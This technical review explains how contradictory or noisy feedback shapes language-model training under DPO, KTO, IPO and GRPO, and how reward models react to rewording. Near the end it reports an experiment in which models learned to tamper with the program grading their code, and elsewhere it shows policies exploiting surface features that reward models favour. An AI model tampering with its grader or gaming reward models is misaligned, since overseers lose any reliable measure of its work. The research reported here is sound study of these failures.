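Each label pushes the policy toward its chosen response with strength 1 − P, the probability that the policy's implied rewards currently give to the opposite choice. Before training, u is zero and every label pushes with strength 0.5. With six labels for A and four for B, the pushes total 3 toward A and 2 toward B, so the policy shifts toward A. As it shifts, each label for A pushes less and each label for B pushes harder. The two sides balance when the implied probability of preferring A reaches 0.6, because 6 × 0.4 = 4 × 0.6. At β = 0.1, the odds of A must grow by the same factor of 58 as before to reach that balance.

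*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and reward-model training have the same best policy whenever some set of finite scores fits the comparisons best. This holds even if the raters don't behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

### Learning from separate good and bad labels

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a method inspired by the two psychologists' theory of decisions under risk. It learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. To use comparisons, it counts the winner of each pair as desirable and the loser as undesirable.

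One of the paper's theorems concerns contradictory preferences. Suppose a majority p prefers A to B and the rest prefer B to A. If

p^(1/β) × π_ref(A) < (1 − p)^(1/β) × π_ref(B)

then DPO's best policy gives the minority's choice, B, the higher probability. The example with starting odds of 1 to 100 meets this condition. KTO's update, by contrast, raises the probability of A relative to B, provided that desirable and undesirable labels have equal weight.

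DPO also raises A relative to B, from 1% to 37% in the example, so the contrast is smaller than it sounds. The theorem compares the end point of one method with the direction of the other. DPO's pushes balance once A has gained enough, whereas in the proof for KTO the net push favours the majority's response at every policy, so there is no balance point. With only these two responses and enough training, A would overtake B however narrow its majority. In practice, the push fades as a response's probability moves far from its reference value, and training runs are finite. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that settling contradictions in the majority's favour conflicts with many theories of fairness.

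KTO also has separate weights for desirable labels (λ_D) and undesirable ones (λ_U). If a share s of a response's labels are desirable, the direct push on its log-probability is proportional to

s × λ_D − (1 − s) × λ_U

With equal weights, KTO pushes a response's probability up when more than half of its labels are desirable, and an even split produces no push. With unequal weights, the break-even share is λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). If λ_D is 1.5 and λ_U is 1, KTO pushes up any response with more than 40% desirable labels. If raters split evenly between A and B, it therefore pushes both up and takes probability away from other responses. With the larger weight on undesirable labels, it pushes both down.

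The tilt can be large when one kind of label is rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight on desirable labels be 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on undesirable ones. In a dataset with ten undesirable labels for every desirable one, that means setting λ_D to between 10 and 15 times λ_U, which lowers the break-even share to between 6% and 9%. A response labeled desirable half the time then gets a strong upward push. They suggest that tilting the weights the other way may work better for tasks where avoiding harm matters more, such as preventing toxic output.

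Ethayarajh and colleagues found that human judges preferred a KTO-trained Mistral-7B model's answers to reference answers in 72.9% of comparisons, against 62.1% for a DPO-trained one. They suggest that contradictory feedback in public datasets helps explain such results, because KTO largely ignores examples that are very hard to fit, some of which are mislabelled. But they did not vary the amount of contradiction in these comparisons, so the results are weak evidence for that explanation.

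### One label per pair

The formulas so far assume that the data show how raters split, but often only one person has compared a given pair. If 60% of raters would prefer A, the single label has a 40% chance of favouring B, and whichever response it favours, the preference will look unanimous rather than weak.

A unanimous preference has no finite score gap, because log(p / (1 − p)) grows without limit as p, the probability that raters prefer one response, approaches 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair that raters would split 80/20. If the few labels available all favour the same response, DPO's best policy gives the other response a probability of zero, however large β is. An opposite label on the same pair would have kept the score gap finite and stopped DPO from driving that probability to zero.

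To check this, they trained tiny policies with three possible responses, using one comparison for each pair. When one response won both of its comparisons, DPO raised its probability to nearly 100% at every penalty strength they tried. They also warn of a case that is more common in real data. When a response appears in only one or two comparisons and happens to lose, DPO pushes its probability toward zero on almost no evidence.

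Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that developers regularise reward models, so their scores stay finite even when the labels are unanimous, and the policy trained on those scores stays closer to the reference policy. DPO has no reward model and loses this protection. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) add in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference holds only at the best policy and does not restrain the policy during training.

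Large language models use the same parameters for every pair, though, so training on one pair also affects others. If many similar pairs have one label each and the labels conflict, the resulting updates partly cancel, much as they would if a single pair had several conflicting labels. The effect of a single label on the policy therefore depends on whether the model learns a general pattern or memorises the pair.

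### Four ways to change the target

Researchers have proposed several changes to the loss. All of them still train directly on pairs, but each assumes a contradiction means something different.

**Identity preference optimization (IPO)** is Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own remedy. It replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one, which asks each label to shift the log-odds of the chosen response by a fixed amount, 1/(2β). (The paper writes τ for β.) If a share p of labels favours A and the rest favour B, the best compromise is a shift of

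(p − 0.5) / β

Under IPO, an even split still produces no shift, but unanimous labels now produce a finite one. At β = 0.1, they shift the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the preferred response starts further behind than this, it remains less likely than the other even when the policy fits the labels perfectly. When there are more than two responses, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's best policy also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons.

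**Label smoothing**, also known as conservative DPO, assumes that a share ε of labels is wrong and trains on each label as if it were a mixture of 1 − ε in the recorded direction and ε in the opposite one. A split of p therefore counts as

p × (1 − ε) + (1 − p) × ε

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, a 60/40 split counts as 58/42 and a single label counts as 90/10. Smoothing adds artificial contradiction to the data, so training on a single label no longer pushes the preference margin up without limit.

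**Robust DPO** makes the opposite adjustment. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, also assume that a share ε of labels is flipped at random, but try to recover the loss that clean labels would have given. A split of p then counts as

(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, a 60/40 split counts as 62.5/37.5. With ε = 0.4, the same split counts as unanimous, because random flips at a 40% rate would explain the entire minority. The divisor, 1 − 2ε, is Youden's index for a judge with equal rates of false positives and false negatives, so the formula is the counterpart of the reward correction used in reinforcement learning. It also has a similar drawback. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, or 25 times as much at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the divisor is zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic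 AI* (2026) notes that no learning is possible.

Robust DPO doesn't solve the problem of pairs that have only one label. In Chowdhury and colleagues' formulas, a label's gradient weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed rate of flipped labels, so a pair with one label keeps pushing the policy in the same direction indefinitely. The correction works only on average, when flipped labels on other pairs push the policy the other way.

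**Soft Preference Learning** is the proposal of Slocum and colleagues, who want the policy to preserve disagreement. They split the usual penalty into two parts. One part, with weight α, rewards variety in the policy's responses. The other, with weight β, favours responses that the reference policy considers likely. The best policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO. Setting α to 1 reproduces the raters' split if the two responses start out equally likely. Otherwise, the exponent β/α flattens the starting probabilities. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and starting odds of 1 to 100 against response A, an evenly split vote raises A's probability from 1% to about 39%. This increase comes entirely from the preference for variety, since the raters favoured neither response.

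With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the methods give A these final probabilities:

| Labels for A | DPO | IPO | Label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | Robust DPO (ε = 0.1) | Soft Preference Learning (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 73.1% | 96.2% | 99.4% | 60% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 95.3% | 99.997% | over 99.9999% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.3% | over 99.9999% | 100% | 100% |

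Label smoothing makes little practical difference at this β, because raising even a 90/10 split to the tenth power leaves almost no probability on the less-preferred response. IPO and Soft Preference Learning change the result much more.

### Testing the remedies

Which remedy works best depends on what the contradictions mean. Chowdhury and colleagues tested a case in which they were pure error. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to complete film reviews with a positive sentiment, and used an automatic sentiment classifier as the true reward. Of the 10,000 training pairs, they flipped 40% at random. After 1,000 steps, the average rewards were:

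| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

Robust DPO performed as well as training on clean labels. Label smoothing and IPO did worse than no correction, which makes sense if they mainly keep the policy from fully following the majority preference, which is always right here. With a separate reward model, the corrected loss also did best, at 0.94, compared with 0.87 for smoothing and 0.78 for no correction.

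The test suits robust DPO unusually well because the flips were random, their rate was known, and every pair had a correct answer. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, where none of this is guaranteed, the advantage was smaller. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how often a model's answers beat the dataset's preferred ones. For Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved this rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

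Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning, which aims instead to preserve variety in the policy's responses. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems, where the most likely approach usually works. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning outperformed it by 10%. Too much variety lowered quality, and the best results came from settings between ordinary DPO and exact proportionality to the raters' preferences. They suggest that noise in the ratings may be the reason. Raters disagree on about 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic dataset, and if much of that disagreement is random error, a policy that matches the split will reproduce those errors.

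### When DPO and reward-model training diverge

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods are equivalent only if, for every pair, the log-odds of the preferred response under the reference policy are greater than −d/β, where d is the true reward gap. In the example with starting odds of 1 to 100, the log-odds are −4.6 and −d/β is −4.1, so the condition fails. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO then optimizes for advantage over the reference policy instead of agreement with human preferences, and can converge to a policy that still favours the rejected response.

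Both methods lead to the same 37%, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof implies, so the example doesn't support the stronger claim that the two then have different goals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reward-model training can also end with the rejected response ahead. Their analysis does show that the DPO loss can fall without making the preferred response more likely than the rejected one.

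They also argue that DPO can get stuck before A becomes more likely than B, because its push towards A weakens as A's odds rise. How serious this is depends on β. Suppose every label favours A, which again starts at odds of 1 to 100. At β = 0.1, the strength of each push falls only from 0.50 to 0.39 by the time A and B are equally likely. At β = 1, it falls to 0.01, and progress could be very slow.

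Constrained preference optimization adds a term that encourages the policy to make the preferred response more likely in absolute terms, not just relative to the reference. This creates a new conflict when two labels for the same pair contradict each other, because no policy can make A more likely than B and also B more likely than A.

DPO and reinforcement learning differ more when DPO's fixed set of pairs covers only some of the responses the policy could give. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical result that DPO and IPO need data covering every response that any policy might produce, whereas reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the best policy would produce. Reinforcement learning still depends on the reward model giving reasonable scores to unfamiliar responses.

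### How both responses can lose probability

DPO's loss depends on how A's probability changes relative to B's, not on either probability alone. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this point about both DPO and IPO. Suppose A and B each start at 1%, with the other 98% spread over responses that nobody has compared. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 split sets a target of making A about 58 times as likely as B. Two very different policies meet it:

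| | A | B | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Policy 1 | 58% | 1% | 41% |
| Policy 2 | 0.58% | 0.01% | 99.41% |

DPO's loss is the same for both policies. Under the second policy, training has made A less probable even though most raters preferred A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that IPO has this kind of ambiguity whenever the comparisons leave out some responses, because infinitely many policies then fit the comparisons equally well.

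The policy that training reaches depends partly on the spillover between similar responses. Lowering the probability of B can also lower that of A, and the loss still improves as long as B's falls faster. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues found that DPO's implied rewards tend toward infinity, often leaving even preferred responses with almost no probability. KTO can have a similar problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable responses both decline.

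Raheja and Pochhi call this failure likelihood displacement and attribute it to the limits of a fixed dataset. One method they describe, hybrid preference optimization, keeps DPO's loss on the stored pairs but adds a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, measured on responses the policy has just generated. In the example, the penalty would discourage large shifts of probability to responses that no rater has seen and that are unlikely under the reference policy, but it would not force A's probability up.

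## Why evenly split feedback can still move a policy

When half the verdicts on a response are +1 and half are −1, they average zero but can still change the policy. The response has a positive or negative advantage unless the policy's responses to that prompt also average zero.

A cleaner test gives every response the same 50% chance of a reward. No response has an advantage, Youden's index (J) is zero, and the average update should also be zero. Yet this training has raised one model's test score by more than 20 points.

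### Coin-flip rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test alongside the one with wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang later disputed. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a simulated coin flip decided whether each answer earned 1 or 0. They set β to zero, so nothing held the policy near its starting point. After 300 training steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

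Randomly rewarding answers with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, rather than 50%, still produced gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Only a probability of zero left the model unchanged, because identical rewards make every advantage zero. GRPO compares each answer with its group, so if most of the rewarded answers were right, most of the penalised ones were right too. The gains therefore can't be explained simply by most of the rewarded answers being right.

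Llama and OLMo models trained in the same way improved little or got worse. Shao and colleagues trace the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing habit of reasoning in Python code that it could not run. It did this in 65% of its answers before training. About 61% of those answers were correct, compared with at most 35% of the answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without, so strengthening the habit would not help it.

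Much of the improvement may therefore have been available without any training. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Adding a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised it to 68.8%, almost as much as the coin flips did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several papers in this area, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outperform the untrained model with a better prompt.

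### How clipping favours likely responses

The habit explains only why more code helped. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code under random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change the policy.

GRPO collects a batch of responses and then, in this experiment, updates the policy eight times on that batch. For each token (a word or part of a word), it compares the current probability with the probability when the policy wrote the batch. Once the ratio passes 1.2, praise has no further effect on that token. Once it falls below 0.8, criticism has no further effect. The same ratios leave very different amounts of room for likely and unlikely tokens:

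| Probability when written | Criticism stops working below | Praise stops working above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The likely token's upper limit is above 1, and no probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches that limit and praise can always raise its probability. The unlikely token reaches its limit after its probability rises by only 0.004.

Between the two limits, random praise and criticism cancel on average. Above the upper limit only criticism still has an effect, so the net push is downward, and below the lower limit only praise does, so the net push is upward. The likely token can fall below the lower limit and be pushed up, but it can never rise past the upper limit, while the unlikely token is pushed down whenever its probability has risen slightly. Over many batches, the policy should therefore concentrate on whatever it already tended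 to write.

To test this, the team removed clipping in three ways, either by switching it off or by changing the batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update, which leaves no earlier change for clipping to limit. Without clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens stayed roughly constant instead of rising, and accuracy no longer improved reliably. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with different batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, and the runs with clipping switched off were so erratic that some reached high accuracy anyway. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but the 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation.

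### The dispute over the gains

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues agree that the algorithm is responsible, but dispute that random rewards reliably help. They trained the same model with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true direction of improvement more closely than GRPO. RLOO, for example, compares each reward with the average reward of the other responses in the group, without clipping or dividing by the standard deviation. With random rewards, performance stayed flat under both algorithms. GRPO raised it substantially with one random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance events) and lowered it with another.

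They also tested a problem without language, a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted toward the action that was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient had no such tendency. This is good evidence for the bias that Shao and colleagues propose, but not for the claim that the bias accounts for a 21-point gain.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that claim. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

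That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Under random rewards the ordinary part averages zero, so its effects grow only with the square root of the number of updates, while the effects of a consistent bias grow in direct proportion. A consistent bias 17 times smaller would therefore match the ordinary part's accumulated effect after about 17², or 289, updates. The training runs are stronger evidence, and they do conflict with the earlier ones.

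Chen and colleagues find that clipping changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so falling entropy alone can't explain the gains. On harder problems from past AIME competitions, the same model's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. The researchers also show that coin-flip rewards can change entropy even without clipping. In a simple case with two responses, entropy falls on average if each response has a probability between about 18% and 82%, and rises if the policy favors one response more strongly than that.

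Their explanation is that random mislabelling hurts strong models less. If c of the 16 answers in a group are correct, assigning rewards by coin flip lowers the correct answers' total advantage by an average of c(16 − c)/16. The reduction is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct rewards would have given those answers exactly that total advantage, so coin flips leave them with an average of zero, however strong the model is. The calculation can explain why strong models fluctuate less in training, but not why they improve.

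Another possibility is that the test problems were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the model was given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The AIME results also fit this explanation. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model.

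Chen and colleagues object that a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs also gained from random rewards. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before training broke down. This shows the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues describe that model's base and teacher as contaminated with MATH-500 too.

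The cause of the gains remains unsettled, but the three teams' results together indicate that GRPO with clipping tends to concentrate probability on responses the policy already favours, even when the rewards carry no information. Evenly split feedback can therefore move a policy toward responses that were initially likely and away from rare ones. Whether this improves the answers depends on how good the initially likely responses were. A single run can also drift far by chance, so a change in one run does not establish a bias.

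### When bad news counts for more

Clipping favours likely responses even though it treats praise and criticism alike. Some learners treat the two differently by design. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) describes one that adjusts its estimates by different amounts depending on whether an outcome is better or worse than expected.

Suppose a learner keeps an estimate V of an action's value. After each verdict, it moves V by a fraction of the surprise, which is the verdict minus V. The fraction is 0.1 for positive surprises and 0.2 for negative ones. With an even mix of +1 and −1, the estimate settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

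0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.2 × (V + 1)

The solution is V = −1/3, although the verdicts average zero. For the estimate to settle at zero, two-thirds of the verdicts would have to be positive. Even a response with six positive verdicts in ten ends up at about −0.14. (KTO's label weights shift the break-even share in the same way.)

This moves the policy away from the contested response only if an alternative has a higher estimate. If every response gets the same even mix, every estimate settles at −1/3 and the learner favors none of them. But if a rival response earns exactly 0 each time, the learner chooses the rival, even though both average zero. It would also choose a rival that always earned −0.3, giving up some average reward to avoid contradictory feedback. With the two rates swapped, the contested response's estimate would settle at +1/3 and the learner would favor it.

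A learner that remembers only an action's worst outcome is the extreme case. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes a 1994 algorithm by Heger that records the highest cost an action has ever incurred. Ameloot's own algorithm, A-learning, permanently rules out an action the first time it produces a bad signal. Under this rule, a response that is equally likely to receive a positive or negative verdict has about a 97% chance of being ruled out within five verdicts. A response that receives 99 positive verdicts in every 100 lasts longer, but the learner will eventually rule it out too.

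This makes sense when a single bad outcome is intolerable and a safe option exists. Ameloot proves that if the learner has a way to avoid bad signals forever, A-learning never discards it. But the guarantee assumes that a bad signal always marks real danger. If raters sometimes criticise good responses by mistake, each mistake is permanent, and the learner may end up with no permitted response at all. Remembering only the best outcome creates the opposite problem. In Ameloot's example, one action always gives a reward of +1 and another gives either +5 or −10. A learner that remembered only the +5 would keep choosing the second action no matter how often it received −10.

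GRPO and DPO have no separate learning rates for praise and criticism. In language-model training, this asymmetry appears mainly where developers choose unequal weights.

### A lone success among sixteen

GRPO can still give positive and negative feedback very different weights, because each weight depends on how the other responses in the group scored. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified form of GRPO's advantage formula. If a group contains s successes and f failures, each success has an advantage of √(f/s) and each failure has −√(s/f). A lone success among 16 responses gets √15, or about 3.87, while each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. In a group with eight of each, the advantages are +1 and −1.

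Suppose the contested action is a habit, such as guessing from the form of the question, that appears in one response per group. It earns one positive and one negative verdict on two prompts of similar difficulty:

| Successes in each group | Weight when praised | Weight when criticised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +3.61 |
| 8 of 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 | −3.61 |

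The same even split moves the policy toward the habit on hard prompts and away from it on easy ones. This is correct because the habit does better than the average on hard prompts and worse on easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the weights in the top and bottom rows about four times as large as they would be with rewards of 1 and 0 and no division.

A correct answer receives the same weight whether the policy guessed it or reasoned its way to it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would get about four of 16 answers right. If one guess succeeds while 15 attempts at reasoning fail, training pushes the policy strongly toward guessing. Wang and colleagues note that clipping hardly helps because it limits the change in a token's probability rather than the size of the advantage. They also find that 56% of the problems in a common maths training set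 have short numerical or categorical answers that a model could sometimes guess.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every success the same weight, even when it is the only one in its group, and scales the failures so that the weights in each group still sum to zero. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, it averaged 36.6% on eight maths tests, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. Most of the benefit came on tests with few possible answers. On MATH-500 it scored lower than GRPO, at 53.6% against 56.6%.

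These weights matter when praise and criticism for the same habit tend to fall in groups with different success rates. They don't explain the coin-flip results, because there every response has the same chance of a reward. Each is as likely as any other to be the lone success, so its advantage averages zero.

### Spillover from similar responses

A response can also move because of verdicts on similar responses, since all of them share the network's parameters.

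In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied why agents that carry out tasks over many steps often learn to repeat useless actions. Repetition occurred more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so its total feedback should have been negative. The usual explanation, that useless actions sometimes occur in successful attempts and share the reward, therefore doesn't fully explain why the agents repeated some actions more consistently after GRPO training.

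The team tested for spillover in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which successive situations differ by only a line or so. They made one update on a single situation and action, then measured the probabilities of actions in other situations. These probabilities shifted noticeably, most of all for the same action.

Suppose the policy chooses a flawed action with probability q, and the action raises the risk of failure by r. According to Liu and colleagues, the average corrective push is

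−q × (1 − q) × r

This downward push is strongest at q = 0.5 and weakens as the action becomes either rare or dominant. In this model, the spillover from similar good actions is a constant upward push, c. If r is 0.2 and c is 0.032, the two pushes balance at q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. An action that starts below 0.8 settles at 0.2, which is still too common, while one that starts above 0.8 keeps growing more common. At the same r, any c above 0.05 makes the action more common from every starting point.

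A response with evenly split feedback is more susceptible to spillover than a flawed one. If its average feedback matches the policy's average, r is zero and there is no corrective push, so even slight spillover can determine whether the response becomes more or less likely. Its probability rises if its neighbours are doing well and falls if they are doing badly. The effect may be temporary, because a good action's advantage shrinks as the action approaches certainty, and so does the push it gives its neighbours. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some bad actions began to decline only after the good ones had become highly consistent, and others remained.

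Their remedy is to train the agent to classify actions as good or bad as well as to perform them. This encourages the network to represent a good action and a similar bad one differently, so that an update on one has less effect on the other. They report that this improved performance. But the method needs a reliable label for each action, which contradictory feedback doesn't provide.

### Praise first, criticism later

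Many learners don't compute a true average, so the order of feedback can affect them. Ameloot simulated Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of each action's value, on a task with one situation and two actions. One action always gave a reward of +1. The other gave +5 for its first 800 uses, −10 for the next 800, and kept alternating. The learner moved its estimate a quarter of the way toward each new result. Although good and bad outcomes were equally common in the long run, the estimate never settled, rising during each good stretch and falling during each bad one.

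With a fixed step of this size, recent verdicts outweigh older ones. If 800 verdicts of +1 have brought an estimate to 1, the first −1 lowers it to 0.5, the second to 0.125 and the third to about −0.16, so three negative verdicts are enough to turn the estimate negative. Starting from zero, five positive verdicts followed by five negative ones leave the estimate at −0.58, and the reverse order leaves it at +0.58. A learner that shrank its steps to compute an exact average would end at zero in either order, but it would respond more and more slowly to real changes in standards.

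Policy-gradient training doesn't inherently give recent feedback more weight. Suppose response A always gets a reward of +1 in one phase of training and −1 in an equally long second phase, while every other response always gets 0. With small steps and a constant learning rate, the average updates in the second phase undo those of the first, and the policy returns to where it began. The same happens if the −1 phase comes first.

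Ordinary training settings can break this symmetry by giving more weight to either earlier or later feedback. If developers lower the learning rate during training, later criticism undoes only part of the effect of earlier praise. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy favours later feedback instead, because it gradually reduces the effect of earlier feedback.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with language models that could tamper with the program evaluating their code. The models' early attempts failed, and they moved away from tampering. Later attempts succeeded, and tampering became the dominant behavior. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering 99.9% of the time and solving only 1.2% of the coding problems. The successful attempts may have differed from the failed ones, so this isn't a clean case of contradictory feedback on the same action. Still, early failure did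 not prevent later rewards from reinforcing tampering, and the models returned to it most readily when honest solutions were seldom rewarded.

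## Reward models whose verdict depends on wording or surface features

Some contradictory verdicts follow a pattern that the policy can learn. If a reward model scores the same answer content +1 when it opens with a friendly phrase and −1 when it doesn't, the average reward for that content may be zero. But the policy also generates the wording, so it can learn to open with the friendly phrase every time.

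Suppose a policy gives response A a probability of 50%, split evenly between two wordings, and gives response B the other 50%. B always earns 0. If A's verdicts flip at random between +1 and −1, both wordings average zero and training doesn't systematically move the policy. If one wording always earns +1 and the other always earns −1, the best policy is very different:

| | A, favoured wording | A, other wording | B |
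|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| After training, β = 1 | 53% | 7% | 39% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | almost 0% | under 0.1% |

The reward model's verdicts on A averaged zero at the start, but A's content still becomes more likely during training, with the whole increase going to one wording. When the verdict depends on the user's wording instead, the policy can't control that wording, but it can learn to answer two phrasings of the same request differently.

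### Scores that ignore the question

Rewording a text can change a reward model's score even when the meaning is the same, and the score can also fail to change when the meaning does. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, described reward model consistency as understudied and focused on scores that fail to change.

Their test, Contrast Instructions, uses pairs of questions that look alike but need different answers. One pair has a question about RAM and a question about ROM, two kinds of computer memory. A consistent reward model should score the RAM answer higher than the ROM answer when the question is about RAM (response consistency). It should also score the RAM answer higher under the RAM question than under the ROM question (instruction consistency). Random guessing would succeed half the time on each.

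Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMa-7B, a small open model, on human preferences about question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. On average, the models scored 53.6% for response consistency and 49.4% for instruction consistency, about the same as guessing. The human scores were 82.8% and 81.7%, based on majority votes by three of the researchers on only 100 examples.

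The same reward models agreed with human preferences in 75.6% of ordinary test comparisons. This is probably because ordinary comparisons involve two responses to the same question, both usually on topic, so a reward model can do well by scoring general quality without checking closely whether the answer fits the question.

The team proposed two fixes that need little extra computation. ConvexDA makes five copies of each training example with some words replaced by synonyms, maps the copies as points according to their meaning, and trains on one of the outermost copies instead of the original. When scoring a new response, RewardFusion looks up very similar examples in the training data and averages their scores with the response's own score, giving closer matches more weight. Together, the two methods raised response consistency to 57.3% and instruction consistency to 54.1%, still far below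 the human level.

To see whether consistency matters for the policy, Shen and colleagues trained two chatbots on questions from the Stack Exchange websites. One learned from a standard reward model. The other learned from a reward model that had also trained on examples in the Contrast Instructions format, which improved consistency much more than ConvexDA and RewardFusion had. The results were:

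| Measure | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, single-turn (out of 10) | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, multi-turn (out of 10) | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Usefulness, human ratings | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance, human ratings | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factuality, human ratings | 49.1% | 50.0% |

The human ratings showed a clear difference only in usefulness. In one example, a user asked whether "lemonade" is countable. The chatbot with the standard reward model answered that nobody can call a single glass of it "a lemonade", then recommended asking for "a lemonade with my meal". The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency, because the better reward model had also seen extra training examples. The experiment didn't include ConvexDA or RewardFusion, so it doesn't show whether either would improve a chatbot.

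### Scores that change with the wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models change their rankings when they shouldn't. It started from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, on which the best models exceed 95% accuracy. It then applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect the ranking. Some were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text or adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs.

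The ten leading reward models lost accuracy across many of these changes, and in some cases did worse than guessing. In the maths problems, the correct solution always gave its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the models' apparent ability to judge maths was a preference for boxed answers. Even when the ranking stayed the same, the scores often changed a great deal, which matters because reinforcement learning uses the scores.

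As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For each response, training minimised

(score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

with α set to 10. On ordinary chat examples, the 28 changes then reduced accuracy by 7.9 points on average, compared with 15.3 for a standard reward model, although training had used only paraphrases. The cost was a fall from 93.6% to 90.5% on the unmodified examples. The team also used both reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, and to select answers for further training. An AI judge preferred the results from the more robust reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

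Ordinary paraphrasing did less damage than the other changes, lowering the standard reward model's accuracy on chat by 5.0 points, compared with 15.9 for the others. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, likewise found that the reward models mostly kept the same preferences when another model rewrote every response.

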